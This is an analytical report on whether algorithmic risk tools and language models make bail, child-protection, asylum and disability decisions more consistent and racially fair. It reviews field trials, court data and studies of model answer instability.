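Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried to separate differences in leniency from differences in whom judges choose to release. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that had used a pretrial risk tool for many years, and compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For example, a judge who released 70 of 100 defendants was compared with the tool releasing the 70 it rated safest. A judge who differed from the tool only in being more lenient would release the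 same people and do as well as the tool, so any difference in results must come from choosing different people.

The judge had jailed some of the 70 people the tool would release, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if freed. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from other judges' decisions, relying on cases being assigned more or less at random. Among defendants with similar scores, the more people a judge releases, the more of the group's behaviour can be observed. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone in the group had been released.

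On average, overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, at the judges' existing release rates. Nine in ten judges did worse than the tool, and the other tenth did better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the number of judges as 62, so about six beat the tool. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

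The judges whose overrides helped overrode the tool about as often as the other judges, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They were neither unusually strict nor unusually lenient, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. An agency that monitored only override rates therefore could not have identified them.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts that the tool lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A defendant's chances then depended on what another defendant had done, and this arbitrary variation persisted in a city that had long used a tool. In a survey, the better judges said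 they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances.

A city could seek the most accurate decisions by letting only its best judges override the tool. That would treat defendants unequally in another way, since telling the judge about being in a drug treatment programme could help a man before one judge but not another. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching all judges to concentrate on the facts that the best ones use, which would avoid this problem if it works. Nobody yet knows whether judges can learn to do this, and a group of six is a small basis for a training course.

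### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence on how an advisory tool affects a judge's decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in which the judge received the Public Safety Assessment for a random selection of bail hearings. A formula turned the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying. Because the researchers could calculate the recommendation for every case, they could also see how often the judge's decision differed from it when the judge had not seen it.

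| Judge's decisions | Without the recommendation (943 cases) | With the recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Signature bond when the tool recommended cash | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash when the tool recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Required cash bail, in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When the judge saw the recommendation, the decision matched it in about 6 more cases in 100, a change unlikely to be due to chance. In a laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, advice from an algorithm changed people's predictions in a similar share of cases, 7 percent. The share of defendants who had to post cash hardly changed, so the recommendation seems to have affected who paid more than how many did.

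The judge misclassified about as many defendants with the recommendation as without it. A defendant counted as misclassified if, for example, he had to post cash but would have come back to court without it. The finding that the tool alone makes more mistakes than an unaided judge comes from the same trial. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the tool in their study, but they held the release rate constant. In the Dane County trial, the tool recommended cash for about 36 percent of defendants and the judge required it for about 25 percent, so some of the tool's extra mistakes came from a stricter cut-off, which the county could change. The tools and the courts were also different.

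The trial can't show whether the tool made judges decide more alike, because the analysis treats the decisions as those of a single judge and compares only hearings with and without the recommendation.

Override rates put some limits on how often two judges can disagree. If two judges hear the same cases, see the same recommendations and choose between two possible decisions, they disagree only when exactly one of them overrides the recommendation. As with grant rates, their disagreement rate is the sum of their override rates minus twice the share of cases in which both override.

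If two judges each departed from the recommendation as often as the Dane County judge did after seeing it, they could disagree with each other in anywhere from none to 49 percent of their cases. If their departures were independent, they would disagree in 37 percent. If they departed as often as the Dane County judge did in hearings without the recommendation, again independently, they would disagree in 42 percent. On those assumptions, the tool would have reduced disagreement by about 5 percentage points.

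Real judges' overrides are probably not independent of one another, because some cases give any judge a good reason to depart from the score. In Virginia, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges departed from the tool predictably, depending on the offender's age, marital status and employment. If all judges make the same allowance for a steady job, those overrides add no disagreement, however frequent they are. A court trying to reduce noise should therefore worry less about how often judges override the tool than about whether their colleagues would have done so in the same cases.

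### Tests of consistency itself

Few researchers have measured consistency before and after a tool is introduced. One test took place in a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about children who may be neglected and decide whether to investigate. In 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children from before the change with about 34,000 from after it.

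Consistency was one of the county's goals for the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince examined the 11 call screeners who had handled a substantial number of calls in both periods. They measured how much the screeners differed in the share of children they sent for investigation, the share of those investigations that led to further action or another report, and the share of the other children who were reported again within two months. None of these differences changed significantly.

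This counts against large gains in consistency but can't rule out small ones. Eleven people is a small group for measuring how much decisions vary from person to person, and according to the evaluation, there was probably too little data to detect changes by children's age or race. The county changed its rules on mandatory home visits at the same time. The score did raise the share of investigated children who needed further action at first, though part of that gain faded. So a tool can make decisions somewhat more accurate on average without making the people who use it decide much more alike.

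The most direct test, and a better one than comparing spreads, is to give the same cases to many judges, some with a tool and some without, and measure how often the judges in each group disagree. *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* reports an experiment that came close. Researchers randomly gave each of 340 judges one of four versions of a case, with or without risk information, and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison. The main result concerns differences between rich and poor defendants, not how much the judges' choices varied.

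In *Do sentencing guidelines result in lower inter-judge disparity?* (2021), the French researchers Bourreau-Dubois, Doriat-Duban and colleagues asked 312 future judges to set child support payments in 48 short cases based on real divorces. Only some of the participants had an advisory guideline, which they did not have to follow. Overall, payments for similar cases varied less among those who had it.

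In some cases the guideline made judges less consistent. Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues suggested in the 2023 version of the paper that it had put judges in a dilemma, because French law requires the payment to fall between the amounts the two parents propose. Suppose the father offers €100 a month, the mother asks for €150 and the guideline says €200. Without the guideline, every judge picks a figure between €100 and €150. With it, some judges stop at €150 because of the legal limit and others go higher for the child's sake, so the range of payments widens. An asylum or disability tool could have the same effect when its recommendation conflicts with something else judges feel bound by, such as testimony they believe.

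In the experiment, trainees decided an amount of money from written cases, and an amount is easier to nudge towards a guideline than a yes-or-no decision about whether a witness is telling the truth. No study appears to have given the same asylum, bail or disability cases to several judges with and without a tool. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the Dane County trial the first randomised test of such a tool in a working court, but it wasn't designed to test whether judges given a tool decide more alike.

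Disability claims would be the easiest place to run such an experiment, because most of the evidence is in the file and the agency has paid people to reread decisions before. If two judges independently decided every file and the tool accompanied half of the files, researchers would need about 1,100 files in each half to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the disagreement rate from 25 to 20 percent. That is more than the 600 decisions in the last round of the agency's national review, which cost $1.7 million, but few compared with the hundreds of thousands of claims its judges decide.

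## Whether group disparities grow or shrink in use

An experiment showing that judges agree more often when they use a tool would not show that they treat Black and white people more equally. Two judges could agree in every case while both jailing Black defendants more readily than equally risky white ones.

A court deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to compare what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the human alone with the human plus the machine, rather than examine the tool by itself, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Suppose judges release white defendants 5 percentage points more often than equally risky Black defendants, and the tool's recommendations, if followed exactly, would produce a gap of 8 points. When judges use the tool, the gap might shrink to 3 points if the score corrects some of their impressions, or grow to 10 if they follow its lenient recommendations mainly for white defendants.

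### Race and release in New York

From 2008 to 2013, New York City's judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Part of that gap could reflect differences in risk. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimated how much of it remained between white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, counting a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct.

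The researchers needed only the average risk of misconduct for each race. Like Angelova and colleagues, they estimated it by extending the trend across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everybody. The estimates were 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants. They used these averages to reweight each judge's release rates, so that they were comparing white and Black defendants with the same share of people who would commit misconduct.

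A little algebra shows how much of a gap the difference in risk can produce by itself. Suppose a judge releases a share *s* of the people who would behave and a share *m* of those who wouldn't, whatever their race. In a group with average risk *μ*, the judge releases *s*(1 − *μ*) + *mμ*, so

gap in release rates = (*s* − *m*) × (difference in average risk).

If *s* is 85 percent and *m* is 55 percent, the 9-point difference in risk produces a gap of 2.7 points. Arnold and colleagues found a similar amount, with differences in risk accounting for about 2.6 points of the 6.8-point gap. The other 4.2 points were a gap between people who would have behaved alike.

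By the most conservative estimate, 87 percent of judges contributed to these unequal outcomes. The racial gap between equally risky defendants was larger among stricter judges, judges who saw fewer Black defendants, and judges who weren't newly appointed. A Black defendant's outcome therefore depends partly on how the assigned judge treats race.

A judge can produce such a gap without hostility. Some may correctly believe that Black defendants have a higher average risk and apply that average to the individual in front of them. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and the law also forbids it. The researchers found evidence of both statistical discrimination and racial bias. However, their method takes arrests as given, so if uneven policing exaggerates Black defendants' risk, more than 4.2 points of the gap is unjustified.

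When the researchers compared defendants with similar charges and criminal records, the 4.2-point gap shrank by only 0.7 points. The recorded facts therefore didn't explain most of the unequal treatment, so one might expect a tool that uses only those facts to remove it.

### The same test for an algorithm

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, ran that test on the same court data. They trained a machine-learning model on the charges, criminal records and later conduct of released defendants, leaving out race, ethnicity and sex. They set the cut-off so that the model would release 73 percent of defendants, the same share as the judges had released.

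| Who decides | White–Black gap in release rates | Gap between equally risky defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New York's judges | 6.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Machine-learning model | 10.4 points | 7.9 points |
| Simpler model, similar to a common bail tool | 9.1 points | 6.7 points |

If the model had replaced the judges, the racial gap between equally risky defendants would have nearly doubled. The gap was clearest among people who would have missed court or been arrested. The model also favoured white defendants among those who would have done neither, but that difference could be due to chance.

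The model knew nobody's race, so the gap must have come through the other facts. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, show how this works for tools that add up weighted facts. Suppose that Black defendants have on average half a conviction more than white defendants who would behave the same way, because police and prosecutors have pursued them harder in the past. If the tool adds 4 points of predicted risk for each conviction, it will score Black defendants 2 points higher than equally risky white ones. In general,

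difference in scores = sum over all inputs of (difference in the input between equally risky people) × (the tool's weight on it).

Every input the researchers examined differed between equally risky white and Black defendants, and nearly all raised Black defendants' scores. Together they added 2.5 points, or 8 percent. Age may have a similar effect, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger.

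The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract the average difference from each Black defendant's inputs before fitting the tool, so that every term in the sum is zero. In the example, the developer would subtract half a conviction. In New York this adjustment removed the gap in scores. Arnold and colleagues also corrected for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, so their version predicted better than the conventional one, with 12.1 percent less squared error. But they acknowledge that a court might find the adjustment illegal because it uses race explicitly.

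Kleinberg and colleagues had concluded from New York data that a model could cut both crime and racial disparities. Their conclusion is compatible with the finding in the table, because they were describing what a developer could achieve with the right design, while the model in the table ranked people only by predicted risk. A court that buys a tool off the shelf is more likely to get something like the simpler model in the last row.

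### Overriding the same recommendation differently

New York's courts never used either model, but judges in Kentucky did receive risk scores and recommendations. Albright's earlier work compared outcomes for Black and white defendants under Kentucky's 2011 law. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that Albright's results suggested judges departed from the recommendations in a way that made bail decisions more racially unequal than they had been before, and more unequal than the recommendations themselves.

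A tool that makes the same recommendation for everyone can create a gap between racial groups if judges follow it more often for one group, just as it can create a gap between two judges if one follows it more often. Suppose judges used to let 50 of every 100 low-risk defendants go home without paying, whatever their race, and a new tool recommends this for all 100. Judges accept the recommendation in 60 percent of white defendants' cases and 40 percent of Black defendants' cases, and decide the rest as before. Now 80 of every 100 white defendants and 70 of every 100 Black defendants go home without paying, a gap of 10 points where there was none.

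Both groups are better off than before in this example, so it is hard to say whether the reform failed. But anyone who adopted the tool to reduce unequal treatment has increased it instead. This harm is also harder to detect than ordinary bias, because an audit of the tool's recommendations would find nothing wrong.

### A randomised trial in child protection

The best field evidence on disparities comes from child protection agencies, which decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. As in a bail court, many officials make these decisions in a few minutes with little information, and mistakes in either direction can be terrible. Unlike in court, the family isn't present, has no lawyer and may never learn of the report. The decision only starts an investigation, and managers can instruct staff on how to use a tool, which nobody can do with a judge.

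*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 child welfare reports. About 170 workers, meeting in teams of about five, discussed each report and had to agree on what to do. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and ignored the current allegation. Workers didn't have to consult it, but they did in at least 73 percent of cases.

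The researchers measured outcomes with statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not the agency investigated them. The trial therefore avoided the selective labels problem that affects every bail study. Hospital admissions involving injuries fell by 21 percent among children whose teams could see the score. That result was borderline significant (*p* = 0.068), but an index combining six kinds of admission linked to maltreatment also fell (*p* = 0.046). The teams investigated about as many families as before.

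Workers also didn't investigate high-scoring children more often than they did without the score, so they can't have been simply obeying it. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, which let them concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. The teams' notes fit this explanation, since teams with the score appeared to focus more on family structure and recent changes. The gains were also concentrated in complicated cases. A score may therefore help by letting people concentrate on facts it leaves out, though a bail judge who sits alone and rushes through a list of cases might not use the time as well.

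Without the score, Black children whose predicted risk was below the median were 60 points more likely to face an investigation than other children at similar risk. With the score, the rates were about the same. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers who saw a low score began to compare a Black child with other low-scoring children instead of with a stereotype. They found no sign of more harm among the low-scoring Black children whom the agency no longer investigated, but the numbers were too small to rule it out.

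The size of that change is uncertain because only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared contained as few as 23. Reports named more than two children on average, so 23 children may come from only about ten families. The differences in hospital admissions between disadvantaged children and others also shrank by 50 to 80 percent, but chance could explain that. A software error made this result appear highly significant in an earlier draft, and the current version corrects it. Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who help build these tools, lead the research programme that includes the trial.

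### Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where evaluators found little change in consistency among call screeners, provides a much larger sample of Black families. About half of its reports involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of its residents are Black. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the gap between Black and white families before and after the county introduced its score in August 2016, using 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019.

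Two of the three researchers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, have a stake in the result. They built the tool under contract with the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data consultancy. They disclose all this in the paper.

| | Gap before the tool | Change after it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, all reports | 10.9 points | down 3.3 |
| Investigation, similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | down 3.1 |
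| Investigation, highest-risk reports | 9.2 points | down 6.0 |
| Removal of a child within three months | 3.5 points | down 1.7 |

The study had no control group for investigations, so something else that changed in 2016 could have narrowed the gap. For removals, the control group was reports of abuse, which the tool doesn't affect because the county must investigate them by law. The gap in removals narrowed for neglect reports compared with abuse reports, though the result is significant only at the 10 percent level.

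When a score is above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, the county's tool recommends an investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline. The gap in investigations narrowed most among these reports, apparently in large part because screeners began investigating more high-risk white families, whom they had previously been more willing to leave alone. The overall gap fell sharply when the tool arrived and then widened again over the following years, but the improvement among high-risk reports persisted. Kentucky's judges also drifted away from the recommendations they received, so it is plausible that the approval rule explains why the improvement lasted among high-risk reports.

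Rittenhouse and colleagues also measured the gap between Black and white families for each of the 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 reports in both periods. These gaps varied less from screener to screener after the tool arrived, which would mean that screeners differed less in how they treated race. Chance could explain some of the narrowing, however. For a screener with ten reports on Black families and ten on white families, the standard error of the gap is about 22 points, so the spread would narrow even without a change in behavior if these screeners handled more reports in the second period.

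It is also uncertain whether the decisions improved equally for both groups. Among families the county chose not to investigate, foster care placements within six months, a measure of missed cases, fell by 22 percent for white families and 11 percent for Black families. The county's independent evaluators had earlier found that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations but may have widened the gap in accuracy. Removal to foster care is also the outcome the tool predicts, so it can't reveal a bias the tool shares with the officials and courts who remove children. The Colorado trial's hospital records are better evidence on that point.

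### Findings that are weaker or point the other way

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, tried to use a software limitation to study the effects of a risk score in another large western county. The case-management system could display the score to teams that met in the morning but not to those that met in the afternoon. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some cases to a less intrusive kind of inquiry. It didn't increase investigations of high-risk families, and the effects faded even though workers consulted the score more often over time.

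This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Haim and Vaithianathan couldn't tell which sessions had met in the morning before the tool arrived, because the recorded times were unreliable. After it arrived, morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, but they may have differed before then too. The paper also gives no estimate by race, which would have been difficult because 44 percent of the children had no recorded race. It is relevant to group disparities mainly because a tool whose effects fade won't widen or narrow them for long.

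Haim and Vaithianathan also summarise two studies that found more mixed results for families' incomes than for race. Parker and colleagues (2022) found that tools increased investigations of poorer families in some counties of a state and reduced disparities in others. Eiermann (2024), covering 121 counties, found narrower racial gaps but possibly more intervention in low-income families. Those tools were used after an agency had already decided to investigate, so they aren't directly comparable with the Colorado and Allegheny ones. But a tool that relies on records of public services will have more data on families who depend on those services, and a narrower racial gap could hide a wider gap between rich and poor.

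### When a tool narrows a gap

Cheng and colleagues calculated what would have happened in Allegheny County in the tool's first two years if the county had always followed its scores. The investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The actual gap, with workers free to disagree with the score, was 9 points, somewhat smaller than before the tool existed. Workers told the researchers that they weighed the whole report and adjusted for what the score couldn't take into account.

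A tool with a 20-point gap between groups can still reduce the gap in its users' decisions, as the example below shows. Each group has 100 reports, and 40 of Group A's and 60 of Group B's have high scores.

| How officials decide | Group A investigated | Group B investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: 50% of high scores and 30% of low ones in Group A, but 60% and 40% in Group B | 38 | 52 | 14 points |
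| With the tool: 60% of high scores and 30% of low ones in both groups | 42 | 48 | 6 points |
| Obeying the tool: all high scores and no low ones | 40 | 60 | 20 points |

Officials working alone were 10 points harder on Group B at every score. Seeing the scores led them to treat the two groups the same at each score, which removed that 10-point difference. A gap remains because Group B has more high scores, and this gap grows as decisions depend more heavily on the score. It may be justified if Group B's scores are higher because its children are in more danger. But if the scores are higher because the agency has watched Group B more closely for years, using them continues an old disparity.

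A tool is most likely to narrow a gap where officials treat people with the same record differently and a score gives them a common reference point. It will tend to widen the gap where its inputs or the outcome it predicts count against members of a group who are no riskier than anyone else, or where officials accept its leniency more readily for some groups. The New York figures suggest that if bail judges there had followed the machine-learning model in half their cases, chosen without regard to race or the merits, the gap between equally risky defendants would have risen from 4.2 points to about 6. Judges who used the score only to check their first impressions might have brought the gap below 4.2, but nobody has tested that.

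Few other courts could make the calculation. Arnold and colleagues explain that their method needs judges to be assigned more or less at random, and some way to observe whether the decision was right for at least the people on one side of it. Bail courts meet both conditions. Asylum courts assign many cases at random but have no record of who was in danger. If a tool narrowed the gap in grant rates between two nationalities, officials could not tell whether it had removed a prejudice or ignored a real difference in danger.

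## Whether the tool itself gives consistent answers

If two clerks enter the same facts into the same version of a bail tool, they get the same score. In this narrow sense, supporters of algorithms, such as Sunstein, are right that a formula has no noise. But a defendant also needs the clerks to record the same facts about him, the software to read them correctly, and the score to mean the same thing in March as in May. Language models aren't consistent even in the narrow sense, because they can give different answers to the same question.

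### How variation gets into a fixed formula

Officials have to record the facts before a formula can use them. For example, a defendant gets four points on the Public Safety Assessment for a pending charge, a prior conviction and one recent missed court date. If he missed that date in another county and the clerk on duty doesn't search that county's records, he gets only two points, so his score depends on the clerk instead of the judge.

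Judges don't reliably correct mistaken recommendations. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe research by Bushway and colleagues on Maryland, where human errors made some sentencing recommendations wrong. Judges became more lenient when a mistake made the recommendation for a violent offence too low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high.

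Software can also fail without anyone noticing. After Allegheny County introduced its child welfare score in August 2016, the program's searches of live databases for a family's history sometimes wrongly returned zeros, as if the family had none. For the first four months, the program also showed a score of 0 for newborns. Most scores were right or close to right. But neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the main fault, so nobody can work out what scores it would have produced in other cases. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the facts of the case, so some kinds of family were more likely to get a wrong score than others.

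The county's call screeners prevented much of the harm because they could still open the correct records. When the displayed score was too low, they sent families for investigation more often than they did families with correct scores. Those investigations led to services more often, so the screeners had evidently seen danger that the score did not reflect. They may have done worse in 41 cases where the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They sent more of these families for investigation, and the families seemed less likely to need services, but 41 cases are too few to be sure. Many of the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and people who have always worked with a score might catch fewer of its errors. If the county had made its staff follow the score exactly, for the sake of uniformity, it would have passed every error on to the families.

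Officials also change the formula. After ICE lowered its threshold for a high danger rating, some people received a different rating than people with identical records had received a few weeks earlier. An agency may have a good reason for such a change, and it can at least publish the change and its date.

### Equally accurate tools that disagree

Even if nobody alters or misuses a formula, the choice of formula is still partly arbitrary, because several formulas can be equally accurate overall but give different results for the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. For example, two equally accurate tools could each label 20 of every 100 defendants high risk but label different defendants.

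| Defendants | Number | Will miss court | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One past missed date, no pending charge | 20 | 6 | High risk | Low risk |
| Pending charge, no missed date | 20 | 6 | Low risk | High risk |
| Neither | 60 | 6 | Low risk | Low risk |

Each tool labels 74 of the 100 defendants correctly, so the county can't choose between them on accuracy, but they disagree about 40 people. Once the county has picked one, all its judges see the same labels, so comparing the judges won't reveal the problem. The labels of those 40 people still depend on luck, but now it enters when the county buys the software instead of when the clerk assigns the judge.

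In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, and asked language models released in 2024 which side should win. GPT-4o matched the court's actual result in 53.9 percent of its answers and Claude 3.5 in 52.9 percent. Both were barely better than a coin toss, which is unsurprising for questions that had divided the judges. Despite their similar accuracy, the two models disagreed with each other 21 percent of the time.

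### Why a language model's answer can change

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes how likely each possible next word is, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a word other than the most likely one. At zero it should always pick the most likely word, but the same question can still get different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which can differ between machines or with how busy they are. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest this as an explanation, though the companies that run the models don't publish enough to confirm it.

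A tiny rounding difference can change the model's choice of word only when two words are almost equally likely. But that word affects the rest of the answer. If the model calls an applicant's account "broadly consistent" in one run and "broadly vague" in another, the two rulings may well have different outcomes.

Any change in the text, such as rewording a question or reordering the facts, can shift the probabilities. A new version of the model has different internal numbers, so it may answer the same question differently.

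### Tests of repeated and reworded questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each model 500 questions, 20 times each, with the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 gave both possible answers to 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 percent. These figures overstate how much chance would affect one litigant, because a single different answer in 20 counts as instability. If a model's answers split 19 to 1, two new runs will disagree about 10 percent of the time, and if they split 14 to 6, about 42 percent. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in them; the model had weighed the arguments differently. Of the 24 questions on which all three models gave inconsistent answers, two concerned social security and one immigration.

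Models from 2026 appear steadier. *Jagged Judges* (2026) measured how often a model's verdict between two opposing arguments changed when nothing relevant had changed.

| Model | Ten identical runs | Random characters added to the instructions | Order of the two arguments reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 1.1% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% |
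| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.7% | 11.8% | 5.4% |

These questions were different from the split appeals, and possibly easier, so the two sets of results don't measure progress precisely. A buyer also can't infer a model's stability from the company that made it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers, and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed at most 0.24 percent of its verdicts on identical reruns, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5 to 10 percent.

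Rewording a question is most likely to change a model's answer when the case is close. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalysed an experiment by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who put five contested legal questions to GPT-4.1 in 2,000 wordings each. The verdict changed in at most 3 percent of the wordings for two of the questions and in 2 to 9 percent for a third. For the other two, the verdicts split almost evenly. Choi chose all five from the sort of dispute that reaches appeals courts, so most disability files should be easier. But this report is about the files on which judges disagree, and those may resemble the last two questions.

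Even so, most of these rates are well below 21.8 percent, Auerbach and Sobel's preferred estimate of the share of asylum applications that two judges would decide differently. If every office used the same version of the model with the same instructions, its answers would probably vary much less than judges' decisions do now.

But a tool can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times to 25 of 30 questions about contracts, and four of those 25 answers were wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on written rules about eligibility and insurance cover. In March 2026 no model passed an ineligible applicant or accepted a claim that the policy didn't cover, so the errors went against people who qualified. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave the wrong answer about one eligible person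 on all three runs. On rules with three layers of exceptions, Opus 4.6 was right 89.7 percent of the time in March and 98.5 percent in April, under the same model name. A benefits agency using it would have begun treating some claimants differently without having decided to.

### Language models as judges

Some researchers have given models cases from earlier experiments on real judges. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a case about a car crash that left a passenger with $750,000 of pain and other non-financial harm. Kansas law capped awards for such harm at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. In half the versions, the court sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the state where the crash happened. In the rest, it sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most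 significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 decided each of eight versions 25 times and gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment gave that answer 52 percent of the time.

The judges' departures from the expected answer followed a pattern, however. All the judges gave that answer in two versions, and fewer than a fifth did in another. They seem to have disliked the cap, which they applied in 31 percent of cases when the law called for it in 46 percent. So part of the difference between GPT-5 and the judges comes from a leaning the judges shared. Posner and Saran also doubt that all the departures were errors, because the South Dakota standard lets a judge weigh several connections to each state. If they are right, some of those cases were open in Fischman's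 sense, and GPT-5 made the results uniform by choosing the same permissible answer every time.

On the same case, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, but o4-mini scored 79 percent and GPT-4.1 only 50. GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule. It chose the state where both people lived in every run, whatever the law required, so it would have appeared perfectly consistent in a test that only repeated the question.

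The tool's answers also depend on its instructions. In *Judge AI* (2026), the same two researchers had GPT-4o decide a war crimes appeal 25 times in each of four versions. As a judge, it mostly followed precedent, and its decisions did not depend on how sympathetic the defendant was. When they asked it to assess the lower court's ruling as a legal scholar, its answers did depend on how sympathetic he was. When they asked it to predict the votes of 25 judges, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version, even when precedent pointed the other way.

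In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) found the same sensitivity on a larger scale. They compared about 50,000 decisions by three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), laypeople, and legal professionals, including judges. The models' decisions varied far less than the humans'. But the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice, whereas the humans balanced the two. Whoever writes the instructions for a court's model could therefore decide how to weigh law against justice, which each judge now decides alone. Newer models might balance the two better.

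A sentencing study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), reports that every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did, and suggests that models can therefore be more accurate. This is good evidence of low noise but weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that always printed the judges' average would get a perfect score on this test even if that average were twice as long as it should be.

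### Learning from decisions that nobody can check

A developer building a model for asylum or disability claims has the same problem as that study, because the only recorded answers are the judges' own decisions. The model learns which claims judges granted, and the developer can test it only by checking how often its decisions match the judges'.

Suppose judges are unanimous on 50 of 100 claims and split 70 to 30 on each of the other 50. A model that always follows the majority will match the recorded decision in all of the first 50 and about 35 of the rest, scoring 85 percent. Now suppose the judges are unanimously wrong on 10 claims, perhaps because they all rely on outdated information about a country, and the majority is right on the rest. A model that decided every claim correctly would score only 75 percent, so a developer who chose the model with the higher score would pick the one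 that repeats the judges' errors.

What a model learns from past rulings also depends on which judges' rulings the developer collects. For *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) trained models on 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts about where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for the judge to consider but doesn't specify how much weight to give each one. The best models trained on one judge's rulings scored 92.85 on a 100-point accuracy scale, compared with 82.63 for a model trained on all the judges' rulings, even though that model had 20 to 100 times as many examples. The single-judge models did not work well on other judges' rulings. Some of their advantage may come from local differences in the families who appear in court, but the result suggests that judges have stable habits, which a model can learn as if they were law.

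Asylum data would also have this problem over time. A model trained on 2022 decisions would learn very different patterns from one trained on 2026 decisions, and no later outcome could show which was more accurate.

An agency could instead leave the model as it is and show it similar past cases with each new one. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this on requests governed by written rules, using six Claude and GPT models. When the past cases were shown without their outcomes, all six models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. Perhaps a strong past case makes the new one look weak. If this happened in an asylum office, an applicant's chances would depend partly on which past cases the search happened to find.

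### What agencies use

Agencies have mostly used language models to find and summarise evidence. In August 2025, the office that runs the US immigration courts issued a policy on generative AI that mainly concerns what lawyers and applicants file. The policy did not ban the technology or require people to disclose its use, and it let individual courts make their own rules.

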